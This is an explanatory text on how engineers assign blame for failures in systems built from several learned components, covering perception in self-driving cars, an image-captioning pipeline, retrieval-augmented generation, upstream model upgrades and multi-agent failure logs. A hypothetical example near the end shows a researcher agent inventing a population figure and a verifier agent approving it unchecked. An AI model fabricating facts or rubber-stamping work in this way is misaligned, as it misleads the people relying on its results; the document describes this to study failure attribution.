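A perception contract gives the permitted estimates for a known true state, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore reverses the contract to find the true states that could have produced the estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the real one. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used learned, reversed contracts for safe control.

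The 2026 study tested the idea on a simulated car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. It combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering methods, which gave 54 scenarios.

| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
| Neural networks | 9 |
| Neural networks with the correction | 42 |

The first row shows the kind of intervention that the Tempe investigators could not report. Replacing the networks' estimates with the true values, and changing nothing else, removed all 45 failures, so the perception system passes the but-for test as a cause of each one. The researchers could do this only because the simulator provides the true state. They had also chosen five kinds of extreme weather to make the networks fail, and the nine safe scenarios were the ones with clear skies, so the 45 failures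 do not show how often the system would normally fail.

The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures and made the successful runs only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the other 12 failures and found that the true state had sometimes been outside the calculated set. They had learned the sets from about 5,000 examples, and the sets contained the true state for 91.2% of their test data.

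By that explanation, the remaining fault lies in the reversed contract, but the steering method also made a difference. The correction prevented all 15 failures with one steering method, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. In the worst weather on the right-hand bend, the third method failed and the other two succeeded, although the perception networks and the correction were the same. This may be because each method takes the car through slightly different positions, so the camera records different pictures and the networks make different errors. If so, a better steering method might have prevented some of the 12 remaining failures, even though, judging by the logs, perception was at fault.

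### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Other recent work tries to make such guarantees depend less on restrictive assumptions. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) criticize existing guarantees for relying on rigid assumptions, such as a fixed limit on perception errors or a single known distribution of them. They combine verification of a perception model with a check of how well that model fits the data, and evaluate the method on a synthetic example and a standard toy problem about driving a car up a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses statistical error bounds that vary with the system's state.

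For *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on systems in which software controls physical machinery, and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but only 8.5% of the subject labels they gave the assumptions concerned sensing or perception, while 53.8% concerned the mathematical model of the system.

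Papers on systems that contained a neural network also rarely stated what they assumed about it. The survey calls the result an "attribution gap". When a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible, or whether anyone had examined the relevant property of the network. In the taxiing system, the derived assumption closes part of this gap because it specifies which outputs are acceptable for each true position.

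The survey is limited because the researchers classified the assumptions by hand, and they say their search probably under-represented work on perception. Some authors may also have checked assumptions but lacked the space to report it. The researchers recommend that authors state the sensor noise, delay and detection rates on which a guarantee depends. They also ask for benchmarks in which only the neural component changes, so that any difference in results can be traced to it.

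## An image-captioning pipeline repaired by hand

The engineers who studied TaxiNet could derive limits on its errors because the aircraft had to stay within a measurable distance of a line. A caption has no such measurable requirement, because it is good if people think it describes the photograph well, and people sometimes disagree. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a captioning system with three trained components, none of which had a contract. They paid people to correct the components' outputs and measured how much the captions improved.

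The system was one of the winners of a captioning competition in 2015. Its components work in sequence:

1. The visual detector, a neural network, lists words for the objects and activities in an image and gives each word a confidence score. It knows only 1,000 words.
2. The language model, a simple statistical model of word sequences, turns the list into the 500 captions it rates as most likely. It does not receive the image.
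3. The caption reranker compares these captions with the image and selects one.

### Two bad captions

The system captioned one image "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the image contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57. The language model built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) adds that the language model had ranked the sentence only 108th out of 500.

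By the but-for test, each of the three components is a cause of the blender appearing in this caption. The blender would have been absent if the detector had not listed it, if the language model had not produced the sentence, or if the reranker had chosen another. It is less clear whether any single correction would have led to a good caption, because, according to Kästner and colleagues, none of the top-ranked sentences was particularly good.

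It is also debatable whether the detector made an error. A score of 0.57 indicates uncertainty, and nobody had specified how high an absent object could score or how much weight the reranker should give that score, so the detector and the reranker are entangled.

In the other example, the system captioned an image "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The image contained no computer, but the detector had listed one with a score of 0.91. Workers removed "computer" from the list, and the scores of the correct words, including "glasses", rose to 1.0. The new caption was worse because it described a person wearing glasses and holding the teddy bear, and the image contained no person. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so it added a person to wear them.

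They call this non-monotonic error, which means that improving a component's output can make the system's output worse. It can make the but-for test give the wrong result. Correcting the detector did not produce a good caption, so the test implies that the detector was not at fault, even though the word "computer" in the original caption came from the detector's list.

Components with specifications can behave in this way too. In the circuit with three multipliers and two adders, M2's output was 2 too low and A2 added 2 too many, so the output G was correct. An engineer who replaced only M2 would change G from 12 to 14, but could then show that A2 had broken its specification all along. For the language model, there is no specification to show whether it was wrong to add a person.

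### Correcting one component at a time

Nushi and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and tested 1,000 randomly chosen images. The workers corrected each component in a different way:

- **Visual detector:** they added missing words to the list and removed wrong ones.
- **Language model:** they struck out captions that made no sense or read badly. They did not see the image, because the language model doesn't receive it either.
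- **Caption reranker:** they chose up to three captions from the reranker's top ten, and the one with the most votes became the final caption.

The researchers fed each correction back into the system and ran the remaining components. Workers then rated the resulting captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
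|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Caption reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected more room for improvement in the detector than in the reranker. The full set of corrections cost at most $1,850, so the researchers could estimate the value of better components before anyone built them.

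Non-monotonic error may also have affected the averages. When workers corrected only the activities in the detector's list, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%, while correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%. Nushi and colleagues attribute the fall to the language model, which sometimes turned the corrected words into nonsensical phrases such as "A woman holding an office". But the fall is seven images in 1,000, which could be chance variation in the ratings.

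### Why the largest gain does not identify the faulty part

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. The components may still have affected one another strongly, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose that ten images need corrections to both the detector and the reranker, and that for ten others either correction is enough. Each correction alone fixes ten images, which adds up to 20, and the two together also fix 20. The totals match even though none of these images has just one faulty component.

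The corrections also differed in strength. Workers could add words to the detector's list, but they could only delete captions from the language model's output. In one example, the detector correctly listed a horse, but the language model assigned the scene too low a probability to generate a caption describing it, so workers had no good caption to keep. The gain of 1.5 points therefore measures the benefit of filtering the language model's output, and a better language model might have achieved much more.

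Correcting the reranker, by contrast, changed the final output directly, because people chose the caption themselves and could avoid those spoiled by other components' errors. A worker who rejected the blender caption would have corrected the detector's error as well as the reranker's. The gain of 15.8 points shows how much human judgement at the last step could achieve, which helps in deciding what to build next, but it does not show that the reranker caused that share of the failures.

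For 19.2% of images, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten, so human correction at this step alone could not fix them. Correcting all three components made 86.9% of captions satisfactory, although only 80.8% of images originally had a suitable caption in the top ten. If the workers applied the same standard throughout, the earlier corrections must have added good captions to some lists that had none.

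### Blaming the first part whose correction helps

A common engineering rule assigns each failure to exactly one component. Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, gives it for a pipeline in which A feeds B and B feeds C:

1. Replace A's output with a perfect one and run B and C. If the final output is now correct, blame A.
2. Otherwise, replace B's output with a perfect one and run C. If the final output is now correct, blame B.
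3. Otherwise, blame C.

In Ng's example, a detector finds a cat in a photograph and crops the image around it, and a classifier decides whether the cat is Siamese. The detector crops the image badly and the classifier gives the wrong answer, although a skilled person could still have recognised the breed. Both components did badly, but if the classifier succeeds with a perfect crop, the rule attributes the error to the detector.

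An engineer who checked the components in the opposite order would blame the classifier for every failure, because a perfect output from the last component is by definition the right answer. The captioning experiment favoured the reranker for the same reason, though less strongly because workers had only ten captions to choose from. Starting with the first component avoids this problem, but it assigns every shared error to the earlier component.

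Some components have no natural order. Ng describes a self-driving car in which separate components detect cars and pedestrians, and both send their results to a planner. He says that testing them in a different order might change the results slightly but that the guidance would still be valid. That is true only if few failures are shared. Suppose there are 100 failures:

| Correction that would remove the failure | Failures | Blamed if cars come first | Blamed if pedestrians come first |
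|---|---|---|---|
| Car detection only | 30 | Car detector | Car detector |
| Pedestrian detection only | 30 | Pedestrian detector | Pedestrian detector |
| Either one | 40 | Car detector | Pedestrian detector |

Testing the car detector first attributes 70 failures to it and 30 to the pedestrian detector. Testing the pedestrian detector first reverses the figures, so the testing order determines which team has to do the work.

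The rule can also mislead the engineer when a failure needs both corrections. If the engineer undoes the correction to the car detector before correcting the pedestrian detector, neither correction helps, and the engineer following the rule will blame the planner, which may be working perfectly.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each component's contribution over all possible orders, so no single order has to be chosen. In the example of 100 failures, each detector would receive 50. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which applies the method to losses made by financial AI agents, notes that the method splits the credit evenly when either of two faults would be enough to cause the failure. The split is also even when a failure needs both faults, so an engineer can't tell from equal shares whether one repair would be enough.

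The pipeline itself can also be at fault. Ng imagines a car whose two detectors perform as well as people, and whose planner does as well as a person given only the detectors' results. The car still drives much worse than a person who can see the road. The planner may need the position of the lane markings, which neither detector supplies. The three-step rule would assign these failures to the planner, but Ng recommends adding a component that detects lane markings.

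### Working without specifications

Kästner and colleagues say that blame is hard to assign in the captioning system because specifications are missing. They compare the system with tax software in which one component calculates income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the tax return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income component is to blame. An engineer can establish this because tax rules determine the correct output for every input, but no such rules exist for captions.

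They also point out that ordinary software often has weak specifications. In their example, a blog uses one plugin that replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another that turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather code. Each plugin works as described, but neither description accounts for the other plugin. The developers can solve this by making the weather plugin run first. Kästner and colleagues advise designers to expect such conflicts and decide in advance how to resolve them. For example, a self-driving car could always use the lowest of the speeds its components output.

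The caption reranker also resolves conflicts, but it learned how from examples. It could learn to rank captions that mention people lower, for instance, if the language model often adds people who aren't in the image. Its correct behaviour would then depend on the other components making their usual mistakes, so retraining one of them could make what the reranker learned harmful.

Researchers have since looked for substitutes for a full specification. *SETA* (2026) uses metamorphic tests, which check how an output changes when the tester alters the input in a known way, so nobody needs to know the correct output in advance. For example, a detector should still find the same objects if an image gets slightly darker. The method records which components fail these tests when the system fails, adjusts for errors they may have inherited, and converts the results into blame scores that add up to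 100%. This scaling assigns all the blame to existing components, even if the real fault is a missing component.

Another possible standard is the system's own past behaviour. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, consider a company that uses one model to predict which customers will leave and another to choose offers for them. If the offers suddenly change, the cause could be a failed data update, a new company policy or a real change in customers' behaviour. They propose a map of how each quantity depends on the others, so that software can calculate which dependency changed. They have only outlined the method, and they acknowledge that the blame may be spread over several quantities. Comparing a system with its past behaviour can also flag changes that aren't faults and miss faults that were already there.

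*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018), a follow-up to the captioning study, used the workers' corrections to predict failures. Its tool, Pandora, fits decision trees, which classify cases by a series of simple conditions. One condition was low detector confidence in the words a caption used, and captions that met it were more likely to fail. A single tree based on the quality of the components' outputs correctly predicted whether people would be satisfied for 71% of images. Always guessing "satisfactory" would have been right for 58%.

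The data also showed that the detector was unreliable on cats. It reported a cat in 20% of the images, but only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of these reports were false. An engineer can conclude that the detector needs work on cats. The false reports are weaker evidence about what caused a particular bad caption, because the images that led to them may also have been hard for the other components. Like the rankings of program code, Pandora's trees find correlations, which someone still has to test by intervening.

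### Retrieval followed by generation

Many current pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG pipeline with four stages. Chunking splits the documents into short passages, retrieval finds passages that resemble the question, reranking keeps the best of them, and generation writes the answer.

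These stages also affect one another. One question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer contained only the words "the country", because chunking had separated it from the text that named the Philippines, and retrieval missed it. The researchers attributed the failure to chunking, although a better retrieval method might have found the passage anyway.

They wrote software that assigns each error to a stage by working backwards:

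1. If more than half of the passages needed for the answer reached the language model, blame generation.
2. Otherwise, if reranking discarded a needed passage, blame reranking.
3. Otherwise, check whether the needed passages contain the main concepts in the question. If too many are missing, blame chunking. If not, blame retrieval.

The researchers also examined 377 errors by hand and blamed each on the earliest stage that had gone wrong. The software agreed with them on about 58% of the errors. Always blaming retrieval would have matched their judgment on 43%. In the most common disagreement, which occurred 40 times, the researchers blamed retrieval and the software blamed generation. One possible reason is that a language model can receive most of the passages it needs and still lack a crucial detail.

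A version that worked forwards from chunking agreed with the researchers on only 47.5% of cases, but it also received different information, so the order may not explain the gap. The researchers' verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers blamed the earliest faulty stage by convention and did not rerun each case to check that correcting that stage would have fixed the answer.

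Leung and colleagues tested the diagnosis on the whole pipeline. They changed how it split documents and had it retrieve and keep more passages. The table shows how many errors the software assigned to each stage.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

The total fell by more than a third, and the reduction came from the stages they had tried to improve. So a diagnosis that is often doubtful for a single answer can still help in deciding what to improve. But because they made the changes together, the results do not show how much each one helped. The small rise in generation errors may come partly from questions that now got past the earlier stages and failed at the last one.

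The logic that connects the stages can also cause more errors than any single stage. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes a system that searches repeatedly until it has enough evidence. The paper attributes 32.5% of 200 errors to retrieval, 31.0% to generation and 36.5% to the system's control logic.

In systems that search repeatedly, one bad result can also change every later search. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) planted errors at known steps to check the verdicts of different diagnostic methods. In one example, the system had to name the president of the country that had set up a joint commission with Satyo Husodo's birthplace. It had correctly found Indonesia at step 1, East Timor at step 2 and the president's name at step 3. The researchers then replaced "East Timor" in the results of step 2 with "Chris Harrison" and let the system continue. It replied that the documents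 did not give the president's name.

They compared two intervention methods. Both repeat the search with clean documents at one step at a time, starting with step 1, and select the first step whose repair leads to a correct answer. One method keeps the recorded results of all the other steps, and it correctly selected step 2. The other reruns everything after the repaired step. It selected step 1, which had no error, probably because restarting there also repeated step 2 with clean documents and removed the planted error. A language model given only the log selected step 3.

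The same pattern appeared across 51 failures with an altered fact at step 2. Keeping the recorded results identified the right step in 59% of these cases, and redoing the later steps did so in 14%. When the altered fact was at step 1, the two methods were right in 88% and 92% of cases respectively, but both have an advantage there because they test step 1 first. The language model that read the log was right in 49% of the step 2 cases, which was not significantly different from 59% in a sample of this size.

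Keeping the recorded results can also mislead. If an error at step 1 has already sent the later searches in the wrong direction, repairing step 1 alone leaves their bad results in place, and the method may blame a later step. Both methods and the language model that read the log needed to know the correct answer in advance. Pothuru and colleagues did not control for random variation between runs, so some repairs may have appeared to work only because the system happened to answer correctly the second time.

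## A car detector that gets worse when a part improves

Correcting the captioning system's word list made some captions worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one component can make a system worse even when the later components are retrained on the corrected output.

They studied systems in which an upstream model supplies its output to one or more downstream models. A self-defeating improvement is an upgrade that raises the upstream model's score on its own test but lowers a downstream model's score on its test, even though the tests stay the same and engineers have retrained the downstream model on the new output.

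Engineers could avoid some of these cases by training all the models together, so that downstream errors also adjust the upstream model. Wu and colleagues explain that this is often impractical because an outside company may own one of the models, teams may retrain on different schedules, and one upstream model may serve thousands of downstream models with conflicting requirements.

### Three sources of downstream error

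Wu and colleagues explain how an upgrade can do harm by comparing the downstream model with three ideal ones. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Expected error of | Before upgrade | After upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The downstream model as trained | 11% | 14% |
| E2 | The best model of the same type that uses the upstream output | 9% | 12% |
| E3 | The best model of any type that uses the upstream output | 8% | 5% |
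| E4 | The best possible system | 2% | 2% |

The gap between the real system and the best possible one is then the sum of three smaller gaps:

E1 − E4 = (E3 − E4) + (E2 − E3) + (E1 − E2)

E3 − E4 is the upstream error, which comes from information that the upstream model loses or distorts. Suppose an upstream model describes each photograph by a list of numbers, and an upgrade makes it better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same numbers. A downstream model that identifies breeds from those numbers will get worse, and retraining it cannot recover the lost detail.

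E2 − E3 is the downstream approximation error, which arises when the downstream model is too simple to use what it receives. In one of the paper's illustrations, the upstream model places each example at a point on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. Upgrading the upstream model moves the points closer to their true positions, where only a curve would separate the classes well.

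E1 − E2 is the downstream estimation error, which arises when training fails to find the best model of the permitted type. In a similar illustration, the downstream model can draw curves but is trained on only six examples. After the upgrade, the best curve is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it.

In the invented figures, the upgrade cuts the upstream error from 6 points to 3 but raises the approximation error from 1 point to 7, so the system gets worse. The upstream model's score on its own test isn't in the equation, so it can improve while any of the three terms increases. Engineers can measure E1 directly but can only estimate the others, for example by trying a more flexible downstream model or giving it more training data.

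### Upstream models whose errors cancel

With two upstream models, the upstream error also includes error from a poor match between them, because the best version of one depends on what the other outputs. Wu and colleagues call this the upstream compatibility error. Upgrading one model can increase it even if the other is unchanged.

Suppose a camera model and a radar model both estimate the distance to the car in front. Each has a typical error of 2 metres, but the errors are always equal and opposite, so a downstream model that averages the two estimates gets the exact distance. An upgrade then cuts the camera model's typical error to 1 metre, and its remaining errors are unrelated to the radar model's. The downstream model can retrain and give the camera more weight, but the best weighted average still has a typical error of

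1 / √(1/1² + 1/2²) ≈ 0.89 metres.

The camera model is twice as accurate as before, and the system has gone from no error to almost 90 centimetres.

An upgrade can also remove useful differences between models' predictions. In another example from Wu and colleagues, the upgraded model makes exactly the same predictions as the other upstream model, so the downstream model loses the extra information the old version supplied. They think this could happen when one model predicts whether people will click on an advert and another predicts whether they will buy the product, because only people who click can buy.

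Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google had already warned about this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), for systems that combine several models' predictions. Such combinations often work because the models make unrelated errors, so improving one model can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors resemble the others'. They summed up this kind of dependence as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a principle that also covers input data and training settings.

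Sculley and colleagues also describe a model that learns to correct another model's output, and a third that corrects the correction. Improving any one of them can make the whole system worse, which they call an improvement deadlock. In a simpler case, a downstream model has adapted to a badly calibrated input, and somebody corrects the calibration without telling the downstream model's owners. Retraining the downstream model should fix that problem, so it would not count as a self-defeating improvement. The paper reports engineering experience rather than experiments, and doesn't measure how often an improvement does harm.

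### The stereo experiment

Wu and colleagues produced the effect in a system that could be part of a self-driving car. Two cameras side by side photograph the same scene. A neural network estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the two pictures. These estimates are turned into a three-dimensional cloud of points by a fixed formula, distance = C / disparity, where C depends on the cameras. Separate detectors then search the cloud for cars and for pedestrians. The researchers tried two detector designs for each task, P-RCNN and F-PTNET.

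The original disparity network was trained to minimise its average error in distance. The upgraded network had the same design but was trained to minimise average error in disparity, which the network's own test also measured. On that test, the average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The table shows the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when they find more objects and raise fewer false alarms. The last column shows the scores when the system used the true disparities.

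| Detector | Original network | Upgraded network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

These scores come from comparing three-dimensional boxes. When the researchers compared the boxes as seen from above, all four scores fell by 1 to 7 points after the upgrade.

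They attribute the fall in car detection to upstream error. Because distance is inversely proportional to disparity, the distance error caused by a small disparity error grows with the square of the distance. The same disparity error causes a distance error 16 times as large at 40 metres as at 10 metres. Training a network on distance therefore penalizes disparity errors at far-away points more heavily than training it on disparity does. The upgrade cut the average disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres, but raised it from 1.11 to 1.20 between 20 and 40 metres and from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond that, and most of the cars were fairly far away.

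This can't explain the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the upgraded network was more accurate. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance. Wu and colleagues suggest that the upgrade made the point clouds of distant pedestrians noisier, which made it harder to learn the shape of a pedestrian. To check this, they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, and the upgrade then improved all four pedestrian scores by 2 to 5 points.

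For P-RCNN, however, the change in training only returned the score to about its original level. The detector scored 34.2 with the upgraded network and nearby pedestrians, against 34.4 with the original network and all pedestrians. With the original network, training on nearby pedestrians alone lowered its score to 30.5. The better disparity network for P-RCNN therefore depended on how the detector was trained.

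The explanation for the pedestrian results is better supported, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the harm disappeared. They ran no such test for cars. The car scores fell by only about a point, and the published figures have no margins of error, so part of that fall could be chance.

### Looking for a fault by upgrading a component

When engineers have no correct output to substitute for a suspect component's, they can install a better version of the component and see whether the system improves. This test can wrongly clear a faulty component. In the stereo system, car detection got worse when the disparity network improved, so the test would have cleared the network. But substituting true disparities raised P-RCNN's car score by 28 points, which shows that the network's errors were hurting car detection.

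A better component score is equally weak evidence that the component caused a failure. The disparity team could have reported a lower error and considered the problem solved while the car detector kept missing cars. Even when the whole system improves, the engineers have usually retrained the downstream model too, perhaps with new data, and the retraining may have caused the improvement. To separate the effect of the better component from that of retraining, they would have to retrain the downstream model in the same way on the old upstream output and compare the results.

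A better component test can catch some self-defeating improvements. The disparity team could have seen the problem for cars before release by scoring distant points separately. They would have needed to know which distances mattered to the car detector, but they wouldn't have needed to run it. The TaxiNet researchers took this approach further by deriving which estimates were acceptable from the aircraft's safety requirements.

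Testing one component alone cannot reveal compatibility error. In the distance example, the upgraded camera model is more accurate than the old one by any reasonable measure. Engineers can detect the harm only by comparing its errors with the radar model's on the same scenes, and they have to repeat that comparison whenever either model changes.

### Replacing a language model inside a larger system

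Many developers now build applications around another company's language model and have to replace it when that company retires it. An upgrade often helps a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work on software problems, solved 49.0% of its tasks using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% using the later Opus 4, with the same added tools. So "changing anything changes everything," taken literally, is a poor guide to whether an upgrade will do harm.

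An average score can improve even as some results get worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but 6% of the questions got reliably worse.

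Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under marking that ignored superficial differences in format. A program that needs an exact format could therefore fail after this upgrade even if the content of the replies is as good as before. A component test can detect this if it checks replies as strictly as the program does. In a small manual check of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar problems, including explanatory text added to replies that should have contained only code.

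The effect of a model update also depends on whether the developer has written a requirement into the prompt. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on individual requirements got worse in 22.9% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left out, almost twice the rate for those it stated. But the models followed the stated requirements less well as the list grew, so developers can't simply state everything.

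Other components may also have adapted to the old model. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers trained three language models to work as a team, then replaced the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a newer 8-billion-parameter one. The team's score on a mathematics test immediately fell by 18%. The drop largely disappeared when they first gave the new model further training on 500 sample situations.

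A new model can pick up its predecessor's habits from the log. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents tasks that ran over several sessions, such as a series of related purchases. When a model with 27 billion parameters took over from one with 4 billion, it did worse than when it had handled the earlier sessions itself. Across several pairs of models, the gap remained when the two histories contained the same successes and failures. In the shopping task, the larger model mentioned the budget and checked its work almost as rarely as the smaller one had. Summarising the inherited history raised the larger model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score with its own history. The experiment compared two histories for the larger model, so it does not show that keeping the smaller model would have been better.

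To separate the effect of a model from that of the software around it, researchers can test every combination. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, did this with several models and four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions. They measured how often each pair finished normally with a result that could be marked, whether right or wrong. For each pair they then calculated

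pair's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average.

If the answer is zero, the model and the harness contribute separately. If it is positive, the pair does better than their averages predict. For some pairs the answer was positive on one set of tasks and negative on another, so a fault can come from combining a particular model and harness on a particular kind of task.

Retrieval systems show similar effects. In a case study in *RAGExplorer* (2026), a system answered 55% of questions correctly with a larger retrieval model and a larger reranker, compared with 59% with the smaller version of each. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that the gain from the best combination of components was only 28% of the sum of the gains from several helpful components tested separately. Some of these components did overlapping work, such as improving the match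 between questions and passages. The paper cautions that the best combination did not contain exactly the same components as the sum.

Testing components separately can also find faults that tests of the whole system miss. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one model found a question in a table and another answered it. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, replacing it in only one role with any of the other four models tested brought no improvement, so the but-for test would have found neither component at fault. Yet the system got every answer right with Claude 3.5 Sonnet finding the question and Gemini 1.5 Pro answering it. A language model that judged each step separately could identify Claude as better at finding the question, even when the final answer was still wrong. Chen and colleagues say that improving one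 component often, but not always, improves the whole system.

Many developers replace a model without running any such comparison. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied 3,931 open-source code changes that mentioned moving away from retired models. In 93% of them, developers just changed the model's name in the existing code. In a slightly larger set, 11% of the changes added a line that checked or evaluated the output. These figures are rough because some of the changes only updated lists of available models. If one of these applications starts to malfunction after the switch, its developers may have no earlier test results to show whether the new model caused the problem.

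## Teams of language-model agents: finding the faulty step in the log

In some applications, several language models work as a team, and one model's mistake can pass through the others before anyone sees a wrong answer. Each model, called an agent, has a role, instructions and often tools such as a web browser. The agents usually take turns. One acts, the log records its action as a step, and the next continues from there. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, note that an invented fact, a misrouted message or misuse of a tool can spread through several rounds and hide the original cause.

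Suppose a team has to work out a town's population density. The town has 30,000 people and covers 20 square kilometres, so the correct answer is 1,500 people per square kilometre.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for the town's area and population |
| 2 | Researcher | Finds the area but not the population, and invents a figure of 40,000 |
| 3 | Calculator | Divides 40,000 by 20 and gets 2,000 |
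| 4 | Verifier | Should check every figure against a source, but approves the result |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Submits 2,000 as the answer |

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure. A reader can do this quickly for a log of five steps, but real logs can have more than a hundred.

### The earliest correction that would have saved the run

A formal definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They write τ for a run and Z(τ) for its result, which is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent i makes a mistake at step t, then τ(i,t) is the same run with that action replaced by a correct one. The steps before t stay as they were, and the later ones change to fit. The mistake is a decisive error if

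Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. In the example, a correct population figure at step 2 would have led to the right answer. The team would probably also have reached it if the verifier had rejected the figure at step 4 and sent the researcher back to look again. Both mistakes are decisive, and the definition selects the researcher's because it came first.

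The result also depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make almost any early slip decisive. If the orchestrator had misspelt the town's name at step 1 and the researcher had found the right town anyway, a run with the spelling and every later action corrected would succeed, so the misspelling would count as decisive. Later papers avoid this problem by correcting only the one step and letting the run continue from there.

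### Labelling 184 failures

Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs from failed runs. The agent teams had to answer questions from two public test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench. These questions often require searching the web and combining what the agents find.

| | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | 126 | 58 |
| Source | CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each question | Magentic-One, a fixed team designed by people |
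| Length | 5 to 10 steps | 5 to 130 steps |

The dataset counts each of the 126 assembled teams as a separate system, and Magentic-One brings the total to 127.

Three experts labelled each log with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason. They divided the logs among themselves, discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

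The experts' instructions differed slightly from the formal definition. If several agents made mistakes, the experts had to choose the most serious mistake, even if it wasn't the earliest. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one of the agents. The labels are therefore the experts' judgments from reading a log, and rerunning the corrected steps could lead to different labels.

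### Three ways to ask a model

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could reproduce the experts' labels. They mainly used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three methods of prompting it:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log one step at a time, says whether the newest step contains an error, and stops at the first one it finds.
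- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The table averages the results over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
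| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method was best at finding both the faulty agent and the faulty step. Reading the whole log at once helped the model compare the agents, but it did worse than chance at picking the faulty step. The step-by-step method found the faulty step most often, though it barely beat chance on average, and it did worse than chance on short logs when the model wasn't given the correct answer.

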